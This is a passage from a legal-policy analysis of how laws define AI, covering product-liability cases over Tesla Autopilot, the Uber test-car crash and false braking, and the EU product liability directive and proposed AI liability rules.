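Including a device in the legal definition of AI helps only if the duties that follow would have made it safer. The table compares each failure with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as if they had applied when the device was made.

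| Device | Closest AI Act duties | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota throttle | Robustness, logging | Small chance of preventing the crash, better evidence of its cause |
| MCAS | Robustness, human oversight, instructions | Large if properly enforced, but aviation rules already had the same aims |
| Assembly line | Risk management | Possibly a safer program |
| Airbag | Accuracy, instructions | Possibly an earlier warning |
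| Pacemaker | Risk management | Very little |

Barr's criticism was, in effect, that Toyota's software lacked robustness, but an assessor would have had to find the weakness. NASA's engineers had access to the main processor's code and did not find it in a study of about ten months, and Barr's team needed much longer. A routine check before sale would probably have missed it, unless the assessor had insisted on the kind of development process that functional safety standards already required in other industries.

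Logging would have been more useful. NASA noted that the car could not record the state of its software before an incident. A record of which tasks were running could have settled the experts' disagreement and, if a task had stopped, revealed the fault to Toyota before more people were hurt.

A specific rule for throttles might have done more than either duty. In NASA's tests, one of the fail-safe modes closed the throttle when the driver pressed the brake, and the engineers noted that a brake that can do this protects against electronic, software and mechanical faults. Barr thought Toyota could have put a similar safeguard in the second chip without adding any parts. After NASA's study, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA was considering rules to require brake override and crash recorders in all passenger vehicles, two requirements that don't depend on how the law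 defines AI.

Boeing's MCAS is the best argument for extending AI duties to fixed-rule systems, because its failures match those duties so closely. MCAS relied on one sensor when two were available, Boeing did not explain it to the pilots who had to oversee it, and it kept pushing the nose down against their inputs. But the FAA's approval rules already required Boeing to consider failures and pilots' responses. The approval failed because Boeing made poor assumptions and the FAA did not understand the system well enough to challenge them. An additional AI assessment by the FAA, using the same information, could easily have failed for the same reason. An independent assessor with full access to the design might have done better, but legislators could require one for any flight control that can push an aircraft's nose down, whatever technique it uses.

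In the assembly-line case, Prodomax had already considered that someone might climb over a wall, and it relied on the wall to prevent this. The AI Act's duty to consider foreseeable misuse might have led it to ask the same question. The safer program was available and took only hours to install, but someone had to insist on it. The airbag's manufacturer also knew about the general danger, and German law already required it to warn drivers of any serious risk it could not reasonably remove.

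## What do liability cases about learned perception show?

Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's self-driving test car both used models trained on data to recognise what their sensors picked up. Each was involved in a fatal crash after its software had detected an obstacle ahead. The disputes that followed were mostly about how the rest of the system responded and whether the person behind the wheel was watching the road. Whether a system adapted during use did not decide any of the disputes described here.

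### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

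The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car had recognised the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, with only a visual alert. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning could monitor up to 525 feet ahead, almost six seconds' driving at 62 miles per hour.

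The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic brake. Mary Cummings, an expert for the claimants, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brake or the brake had failed by itself, because the systems were so interdependent. The claimants blamed this difficulty on the system's complex algorithms, but a complex system can be hard to analyse whether or not it changes in use.

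Tesla improved Autopilot with data from customers' cars and sent out new versions as software updates. The networks did not retrain in McGee's car. A new Tesla does calibrate its cameras during its first miles, but nobody blamed the calibration for the crash. This calibration is a minor form of adaptation, much like the way the Toyota throttle relearns its resting position.

### What the jury had to decide

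Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims that the car was defectively manufactured and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it (Fortune, 2025). The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went to the jury. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) lists three alleged design defects: drivers could use Autopilot on roads like this one, the system did too little to make them pay attention, and the emergency brake responded only to obstacles in the car's own lane.

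The first was simple to prove. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. The evidence on attention concerned Autopilot's "strikeouts", in which the system turned itself off after a driver ignored repeated warnings. The driver could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months of ownership. He had already had one on the day of the crash and was one warning chime away from another.

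Marketing mattered too, even without the misrepresentation claim. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, and he did not think Elon Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. He knew he was responsible for driving, but testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself.

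In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of those damages was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled separately.

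Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted the theories about road limits and driver monitoring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, assumes the jury also accepted the braking theory. All three theories concern limits that engineers chose for the system, and a jury could have reached the same result even if people had written every line of the code that recognised the Tahoe.

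Tesla mainly argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture, so the argument is serious, particularly about braking for objects outside the lane. It is weaker on the other two theories. The car could already distinguish a highway from a country road, since it applied a different speed limit. Since 2017, General Motors had also been selling a Cadillac with both map-based road limits and a camera that monitored the driver's face.

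Tesla has a stronger argument on causation. The claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. When Judge Bloom let the case go to trial, she held that the claimants did not have to rule out that possibility with certainty, because at that stage a court must draw reasonable inferences in their favour. She also rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was indisputably the sole cause, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause.

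In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

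The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Tesla argues that Florida caps them at three times its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $128 million. It also argues that Florida law allows none here, citing *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about a driver who died in a Model 3 in 2019. A Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in that case because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury, according to *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025).

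### Other claims against Tesla

Tesla won the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a California highway in 2019 and hit a tree, killing him and injuring his two passengers. Their lawyer argued that the system had sent an excessive steering command, and cited an internal Tesla safety analysis from 2017. Tesla blamed "classic human error", and jurors heard that Lee had a drink with dinner, as Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2023, the jury found no manufacturing defect. Jurors took four days and split nine to three, although Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says they had no trouble reaching this conclusion.

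The steering claim came closer than anything in the Benavides case to alleging that the automation itself made a mistake. It still concerned how the car behaved as sold, and the jury had to choose between a faulty command and a driver's error.

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot's limitations had caused it to steer the car out of its lane and into the area between the highway and an exit ramp. Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Perception contributed to the crash, since worn lane markings made it harder for the car to follow the lane. Tesla settled with his family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before the trial.

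Other cases were mainly about marketing. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway, about 12 minutes after engaging Autopilot. His family argued that Tesla and Musk had led him to trust the system too much. The judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", and Tesla settled in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, undid a certified class action by buyers who accused Tesla of misleading them about self-driving.

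Some claims fail before a jury considers the technology. In *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (2023), the claimants alleged that a Model X had accelerated by itself and that its collision-mitigation features were badly designed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for Tesla without a trial because the claimants had not produced enough evidence for either theory.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

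On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
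|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, detected by radar | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, detected by lidar (a laser sensor) | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still, then that it would continue along the next lane |
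| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Could no longer steer around it, and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The operator took the steering wheel two hundredths of a second before the impact and braked after it.

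The learned part of the system detected Herzberg in good time but did not classify her consistently. Hand-written rules then made this inconsistency much more dangerous. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

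Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the software often raised false alarms, and they did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to act. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

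With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, about 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, braking without delay at 7 metres per second squared, which a car can manage on a dry road, would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 miles per hour. The real figure would have been somewhat higher because brakes take time to reach full force.

Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system switched on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

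The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety assessments and supervision of operators. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no civil court examined the software. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software changed its own rules during the drive. Uber changed them after the crash, removing the delay and making the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

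### Cars that brake for nothing

False alarms are dangerous because a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road can be hit from behind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this point in Tesla's defence, arguing that an automatic brake that responded to objects outside the lane would produce more false alarms.

A detector typically gives each object a score, and engineers set the threshold score at which the car brakes. Lowering the threshold reduces missed obstacles but causes more false braking. If a car passes 1,000 harmless objects on each trip and mistakes one in 100,000 for an obstacle, it will brake unnecessarily about once in every 100 trips. Learned and hand-written detectors both have this trade-off.

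US owners have sued several manufacturers over false braking, usually for the lost value of their cars. What is known about the technology differs from one to the next:

- **Nissan** used radar in the cars at issue. Radar systems can pick out obstacles with hand-written signal processing, and it is unclear whether any part of Nissan's was learned.
- **Honda** combined radar with a camera in the CR-Vs and Accords at issue in *Cadena v. American Honda*. Camera systems of that period often used learned classifiers, but that does not establish that Honda's did.
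- **Tesla** certainly used learned models. A driver who filed a proposed class action in California in 2022 complained of sudden braking in cars that relied on cameras and neural networks.

The Nissan case produced the most useful ruling. A federal court had certified classes of owners in ten states, but the Sixth Circuit set that decision aside in November 2024, partly because Nissan had updated the braking software over the years. If the updates had changed how the brakes behaved, the owners might not all have had the same defect. The Sixth Circuit also faulted the lower court for not properly testing the claimants' expert evidence. The appeals court did not decide whether the brakes were defective, and its reasoning did not depend on whether Nissan's software had learned from data.

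### When the change is the defect

Updates complicated the Nissan owners' claim, but a Tesla owner's claim was about an update itself. He alleged that a 2019 update had reduced the maximum battery voltage of his Model S, and with it the car's range. In 2021 Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the claim, which covered 1,743 cars, although the reduction had been temporary for most of them. The alleged defect was a change made after release, but Tesla had made it deliberately, and the cars had not adapted to anything they sensed.

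In the Benavides case, Cummings thought that a later software update would probably have prevented the crash. Tesla issued the update in its December 2023 recall of cars with Autopilot, to place stricter controls on inattentive drivers. Cummings reasoned that these controls would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. The recall did not settle whether the controls were strict enough, and NHTSA opened a new investigation after 20 further crashes.

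A claim about a product that changed itself would face an additional difficulty, because claimants generally have to prove that the defect existed when the product left the manufacturer. Suppose that after a year on the road, a car's braking system learned to ignore cyclists. Its maker could argue that the system was safe when sold. The claimant would have to reply that the defect was the learning procedure, which was in the car from the beginning and allowed the system to learn something dangerous. A court might well accept that argument, but none of the cases discussed here has tested it.

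### The cases compared

The table covers these disputes and the earlier ones about fixed-rule automation. It includes only one of the false-braking suits, the one against Nissan, because of the appeal ruling. "Slight" means the product adjusted a few stored settings while in use.

| Dispute | Sensing | Learning before release | Adaptation in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota throttle | Yes | No | Slight | Jury found for the claimants, then Toyota settled |
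| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | No | No | Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash |
| Michigan assembly line | Yes | No | No | Product liability claims continued |
| BMW airbag | Yes | No | No | Returned to the appeal court |
| Heart implants | Yes | No | No | Maker liable for necessary replacements |
| Tesla, Benavides | Yes | Yes | Slight | $243 million verdict, under appeal |
| Tesla, Lee | Yes | Yes | Slight | Tesla won at trial |
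| Tesla, Huang | Yes | Yes | Slight | Settled |
| Tesla, Mendoza | Yes | Yes | Slight | Settled |
| Tesla, Banner | Yes | Yes | Slight | Punitive damages barred |
| Tesla, Djemil | Yes | Yes | Slight | Tesla won without a trial |
| Tesla buyers' class action | Yes | Yes | Slight | Class action undone on appeal |
| Uber test car | Yes | Yes | No | Settled |
| Nissan false braking | Yes | Unclear | No, but Nissan updated it | Class certification set aside |
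| Tesla battery update | Yes | Not at issue | No, but Tesla updated it | Settled |

Neither sensing nor learning separates the successful claims from the others. Every product in the table has sensors, and the $243 million verdict against Tesla and Tesla's wins in Lee and Djemil all concerned cars with learned models. Claimants lost none of the five fixed-rule disputes, but for two of those the table shows only an interim ruling.

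### The limits of case evidence

This table does not show that adaptation in use is harmless, because few products on the road or in factories adapt in any important way. If one automated product in 50 did, and such products caused disputes as often as the rest, a random set of 15 disputes would include none of them about 74 per cent of the time.

These 15 are also far from random. Many claims like the Benavides family's were dismissed or settled before trial, according to Fortune (2025), and theirs would have been settled too if Tesla had accepted a $60 million offer. A settlement shows what a company would pay to end a case, which depends on publicity and legal costs as well as on the product. The outcome also depends on whether the victim was the driver. Marquette Law School notes that in most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have recovered nothing. Benavides Leon was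 a bystander, so a jury's finding that Tesla was one-third responsible led to a very large award.

Other claims fail because expert evidence is expensive. A New York driver who blamed a faulty touchscreen for her accident lost in January 2026 because she had no expert witness, according to Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026). Manufacturers also hold much of the evidence. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. Proof would be harder still for a product that kept adapting, because the rule that caused the accident might be gone by the time experts examined the product.

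Some US claims cannot go ahead. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law barred state-law claims over the safety of a device that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements, and the ruling generally does not apply to devices cleared through the FDA's less demanding route, such as the Omnipod 5 insulin pump. But an adaptive device with premarket approval could injure people without a court ever ruling on its design.

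Liability also works slowly, and only after someone has been hurt. Tesla's recall came more than four years after Benavides Leon's death. The jury reached its verdict six years after the death, and the appeal is still pending in the eighth year.

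## How good is the case for an adaptation test, and what are the alternatives?

The strictest version of the sensing-and-adaptation test is the easiest to defend. It counts a system as AI only if the system changes the rules it follows after release. On looser readings of "adapts", the test either covers every thermostat or amounts to a test for machine learning. A supporter of the strict version can argue that the checks a system passed before release may no longer apply once it changes itself, that ordinary automation already has safety rules, and that a narrow definition spares makers of simple software from AI rules.

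### Checks made before release

A safety certificate describes the product that an inspector examined, so it may no longer be accurate if the product later changes its own rule. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Weitzel reviews 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and criticises most of them for not distinguishing frozen models from models that keep learning. As a model learns, it becomes less like the one its developer delivered. Weitzel suggests that holding the developer responsible could eventually be like convicting Apple of a crime someone committed on a Mac. Developer responsibility might still be right for machines designed to change, but Weitzel wants legislators to choose it deliberately.

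The third X-15 supports this argument, since its controller passed years of flight tests before it set dangerous gains. But engineers can sometimes check in advance every rule that an adaptive system could reach. In the heated room example, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, suppose the heating responds to the thermometer 15 minutes late. With a constant gain, a growing oscillation can start only if *K* exceeds about 6.3. If the designers let the controller tune *K* but cap it at 4, an inspector can confirm before sale that the heating will stay stable, whatever gain the controller sets. Nobody can do such a simple calculation for a neural network with millions of adjustable parameters. The danger of adaptation therefore depends on how much a system can change, which a yes-or-no test doesn't measure.

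Systems that never change can also turn out to be less safe than their approval suggested. Boeing's MCAS followed the same rule at the time of each crash as when the FAA approved the aircraft. A frozen medical model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners. Under the strict test, its manufacturer could stay outside the law by leaving the old model in place, even if an adaptive model would be safer.

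The risk that an approval becomes outdated is a good reason to check adaptive systems again, but it does not explain why a law should ignore frozen ones. Weitzel doesn't conclude that a law should ignore them, and recommends that legislators who want to regulate the most powerful models focus on machine learning. Weitzel also notes that GPT-4, one of those models, does not change its parameters in response to users' feedback.

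### The avoidance problem

Suppose a carmaker collects images from its customers' cars, retrains its pedestrian detector at headquarters and sends out a new version every week. Each car's rule changes weekly, but the strict test does not cover the detector because no car changes its own rule. The test does cover a furnace controller that adjusts a single number.

The carmaker can reply that it tests each version before release, whereas a car that retrained itself would skip this step. That difference is real, but the strict test does not require the carmaker to test anything. Frequent updates are also risky even with good testing. If one update in ten makes the detector more dangerous, and the carmaker's tests catch 95 per cent of those, then 1 update in 200 is harmful and undetected. Over a year of weekly updates, the chance that at least one such update reaches customers is 1 − 0.995⁵²,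 or about 23 per cent.

Drafters could try to close this gap by treating the cars and the carmaker's servers as one system, which senses through the cars' cameras and adapts at headquarters. The carmaker might then ask an engineer to approve each version, and argue that a person had changed the rule. If drafters instead counted every change a manufacturer makes as adaptation, the definition would cover any product that receives software updates. A limit on frequency, such as one new version a month, would be arbitrary, because one large update can change a product's behaviour more than a year of small ones.

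A company could also freeze a model and store what the system learns in a separate memory. It would then be legally unclear whether the memory was part of the rule.

### Existing rules for ordinary automation

A US rule already covers stability control, so an AI law would add little. But existing rules also cover some adaptive products, such as the Omnipod 5 insulin pump. If existing regulation is a reason to leave stability control out of an AI law, it is also a reason to leave out the pump, which the strict test includes.

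Existing rules fit learned models worst, because developers cannot trace trained parameters to written requirements and few rules cover the quality of training data. The strict test would leave the frozen pedestrian detector to these rules, even though an AI law would add a lot to them.

Nevada exempted ordinary automation more directly. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo describes the state's 2011 definition of an autonomous vehicle, which referred to artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning. In 2013, legislators rewrote the definition to exclude driver assistance, including emergency braking, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, unless these features let the car drive without a human controlling or monitoring it. This exclusion depends on what the system does, so it applies equally to learned and hand-written software. It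 also avoids any argument about the word "adaptive", which is already used for cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, often under a fixed rule.

### How much simple software the test would spare

Broad definitions of AI can cover absurd things. Weitzel found that a quarter of the jurisdictions in the review use definitions that would include a sundial or a cheap calculator, and that another third do not define AI at all. About 31 per cent of the definitions rely on inference, a criterion that Weitzel thinks excludes very little. Even a chart that converts cups to litres can be said to infer, in the sense that it uses a simple model to derive a new statement from an old one.

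The EU tried to prevent this result by explaining that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel calls that explanation incoherent, citing Alan Turing's proof that a machine can carry out any computation just by following rules to read and change symbols on a tape and move along it. On this view, even the largest language model only does a large amount of basic data processing.

Turing's proof does not support such a sweeping conclusion, because a court can still ask whether people or data determined a system's rule, even though both kinds of rule run on the same elementary operations. The conversion chart is better evidence for Weitzel's more modest point that legislators need to explain what they mean by "infers".

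The strict adaptation test easily excludes the sundial, the calculator and the chart. But it also excludes software that doesn't change, even if that software is complex and harmful. It covers a thermostat that learns when to turn on, but not a frozen neural network with a billion parameters.

AI researchers do not seem to use the term this way. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 researchers whether they agreed that each of six technologies was based on AI. The shares who agreed at least somewhat were:

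- 93 per cent for Apple's voice assistant, Siri;
- 80 per cent for automated licence plate readers;
- 74 per cent for software that compares police booking photographs;
- 60 per cent for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner;
- 11 per cent for an infrared camera;
- none for binoculars.

Plate readers and photo comparison software can use models that stay fixed between updates. The strict test would exclude such systems, even though most of the researchers considered both technologies AI. The researchers were more evenly split on the Roomba, perhaps because it senses furniture and changes direction, which some people regard as intelligent and others as merely responsive.

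In a second survey, Krafft and colleagues gave 86 researchers four sample definitions of AI. Two compared AI with human thought or behaviour, and two described rational thought or behaviour. Of the researchers, 65 per cent chose one of the rational definitions. One of these, Google's "computer programming that learns and adapts", resembles the adaptation test. The other, from the European Commission, is about analysing an environment and acting to achieve goals. Because the 65 per cent figure combines the two, it does not show how many researchers associate AI with adaptation.

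Krafft and colleagues also examined 40 policy documents. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57 per cent of the definitions in the others compared AI with humans. Krafft and colleagues worry that such comparisons lead policymakers to focus on hypothetical future machines. They recommend the OECD's 2019 definition because it includes technologies already in use, although it arguably also includes thermostats. Their figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers they surveyed were volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, and the documents came from companies and non-governmental organisations as well as governments.

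### Whether a law needs to define AI

Legal scholars had doubts about defining AI years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), objects that a definition based on goals replaces one hard-to-define word with another. If a goal is any objective that someone can state precisely, even a stamping machine has one. A definition based on rational action covers harmless chess programs but excludes irrational programs, which may be more dangerous because they are harder to predict.

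Scherer settles for a definition he admits is circular, covering machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. But a company's liability would depend on that definition under his proposal, which gives makers of officially certified AI systems limited liability and makers of uncertified ones strict liability. One advantage of the adaptation test is that a controller that revises its own rule will still be adaptive in 50 years, whereas people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once computers can do it, as happened with chess.

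Calo's account of robots resembles the sensing-and-adaptation test more closely. He describes a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This excludes a laptop with a camera, which doesn't act, and a remote-controlled car with a camera, which relies on a human for the processing. Calo treats all three elements as matters of degree, so a thermostat is a robot to a small extent.

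Calo calls this "just a technical definition" and thinks the law should focus on what robots make possible. One quality he considers important is emergence, meaning useful behaviour that nobody could have predicted. Emergence is closer than adaptation to what worries many regulators. A neural network that has stopped learning can still surprise its developers, while a furnace controller that adapts by re-estimating one number usually won't.

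Jack Balkin, another law professor, replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that lawyers should not consider a technology's essential characteristics apart from how people use it. Self-tuning controllers, for example, could use the same method to keep a house comfortable or to control the flow of a drug into a patient's vein, and a law based only on adaptation would treat the two products alike.

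Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI. They advise legislators to "regulate verbs, not nouns", that is, to write rules about behaviour. The US stability-control rule does this in part by specifying how quickly a car must stop rotating after a sharp manoeuvre. If a law has to single out robots, Casey and Lemley would let courts identify them case by case, using six criteria. They think any fixed definition should be temporary and written by regulators, not legislators. Case-by-case decisions suit disputes about past accidents but are less useful to a manufacturer that needs to know before sale whether its product requires an inspection.

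Schuett offers an approach that works better before a system is sold. Schuett wants a legal definition to avoid over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements, so Schuett recommends that laws instead name the technique, application or capability that creates a risk. Each is too crude by itself, but legislators can combine them. Schuett's example is a regulation that applies to facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples. A road safety law could similarly cover learned models that trigger a car's brakes.

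By these criteria, the strict adaptation test is flexible because it does not depend on any particular technique. It is also fairly practicable, since developers usually know whether their product changes its own parameters. Its precision depends on how carefully drafters distinguish a system's rule from the data the rule uses. Its main weakness is coverage, because it includes a thermostat that learns but excludes a pedestrian detector whose parameters no longer change.

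The same debate has continued over robots. In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, Alden and Michael (2026) advise legislators to regulate "autonomy, not anatomy". A law about humanoid robots could miss a wheeled robot with the same vulnerabilities, while a loosely worded law about warehouse robots could cover robot vacuum cleaners. Their think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, has published its own scale of autonomy in *The Two Axes of Robot Classification*. The scale describes a low-autonomy robot as "adapting" its movements to sensor readings within action sequences specified by people. "Adapting" here means responsiveness, so a legislature that combined the scale with a strict adaptation test would be using the word in two senses.

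### Liability for all software

One alternative is to cover all software, as the EU's new product liability rules do. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) applies to all movable goods and expressly includes software, whether a customer runs it on a device, uses it online or buys it inside a machine. The main exception is free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. The directive covers all four test systems without anyone having to decide which of them are AI.

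According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Consumers will also be able to claim for lost data (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). But each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria acts, people injured there may be unable to use the new rules against a manufacturer, because a directive does not normally bind private companies directly.

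A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The braking system in the earlier example learns to ignore cyclists after a year on the road, and a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. Recital 50 rules out this defence if the defect came from software within the manufacturer's control, and it lists updates and machine learning algorithms together.

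This treatment largely solves the avoidance problem for liability. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. The carmaker that retrains its detector every Monday is therefore responsible for later defects, just as it would be if the cars retrained themselves.

The directive also treats updates and continuous learning alike when they substantially modify a product. The modified product counts as newly put on the market when the change takes place, and the usual ten-year limit on liability restarts. A car sold in 2025 could arguably come under the new directive if an update in 2027 substantially modified it, but no court has decided this yet.

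Claimants still have to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. Courts should presume that a product is defective in these situations:

- the manufacturer does not disclose evidence that it has a duty to disclose;
- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to protect people from harm;
- the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

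The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. Courts can also help a claimant who, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects. The claimant then only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. Recital 48 cites machine learning as an example of complexity that can justify this help, but it also mentions innovative medical devices. An EU claimant with a case like Jean Bookout's could ask for the same help without arguing that the car's throttle was AI.

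Definitions of AI still matter indirectly, because breaking a safety requirement can lead to a presumption that the product was defective. Once the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, this presumption will help someone injured by a learned lift-door controller that keeps none. It may not help someone injured by a hand-written controller with the same fault, unless another law required that controller to keep logs.

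Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, so it cannot replace checks before sale. The directive does not cover several kinds of harm, including discrimination, purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. If the self-tuning controller overheats the factory's furnace, an injured worker can claim under the directive, but the factory's owner cannot claim for damage to the furnace.

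### Liability rules that depend on AI

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have covered fault-based claims, including claims against companies that use AI systems made by others. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

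Both forms of help depended on the AI Act's definition. It can be impossible to tell from a finished product whether its rule came from data or from people, as Poretschkin and Naeven's credit scorecards showed. A claimant might therefore have needed the development records to show that a product was AI, but would have had no right to them under the proposal unless it was. The product liability directive avoids this problem because its rules on evidence apply to every product.

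Some EU politicians want to revive the idea. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an October interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member of the Parliament as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," and reports that lawmakers are divided.

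The comparison supports general product liability more than it supports a special AI law. The old directive already covered chargers, and the new one extends the same kind of liability to software. A new AI law could still help with harms product liability leaves out, such as discrimination, and with claims against companies that use AI carelessly.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers, which could help claimants in states where courts have not settled whether software is a product. As introduced, it defines AI systems broadly enough to include symbolic models and other computational methods, whether static or dynamic, so a frozen model qualifies, and the program in an electronic thermostat arguably does too. This definition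 comes close to covering all software, and it would be simpler to cover all software explicitly. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026.

### Functions whose failure endangers people

A safety law could instead cover any automated function whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The EU AI Act uses a similar idea to identify safety components, but only for systems that already qualify as AI. A law without that condition would apply the same duties to stability control and the pedestrian detector, since a failure of either could cause a crash.

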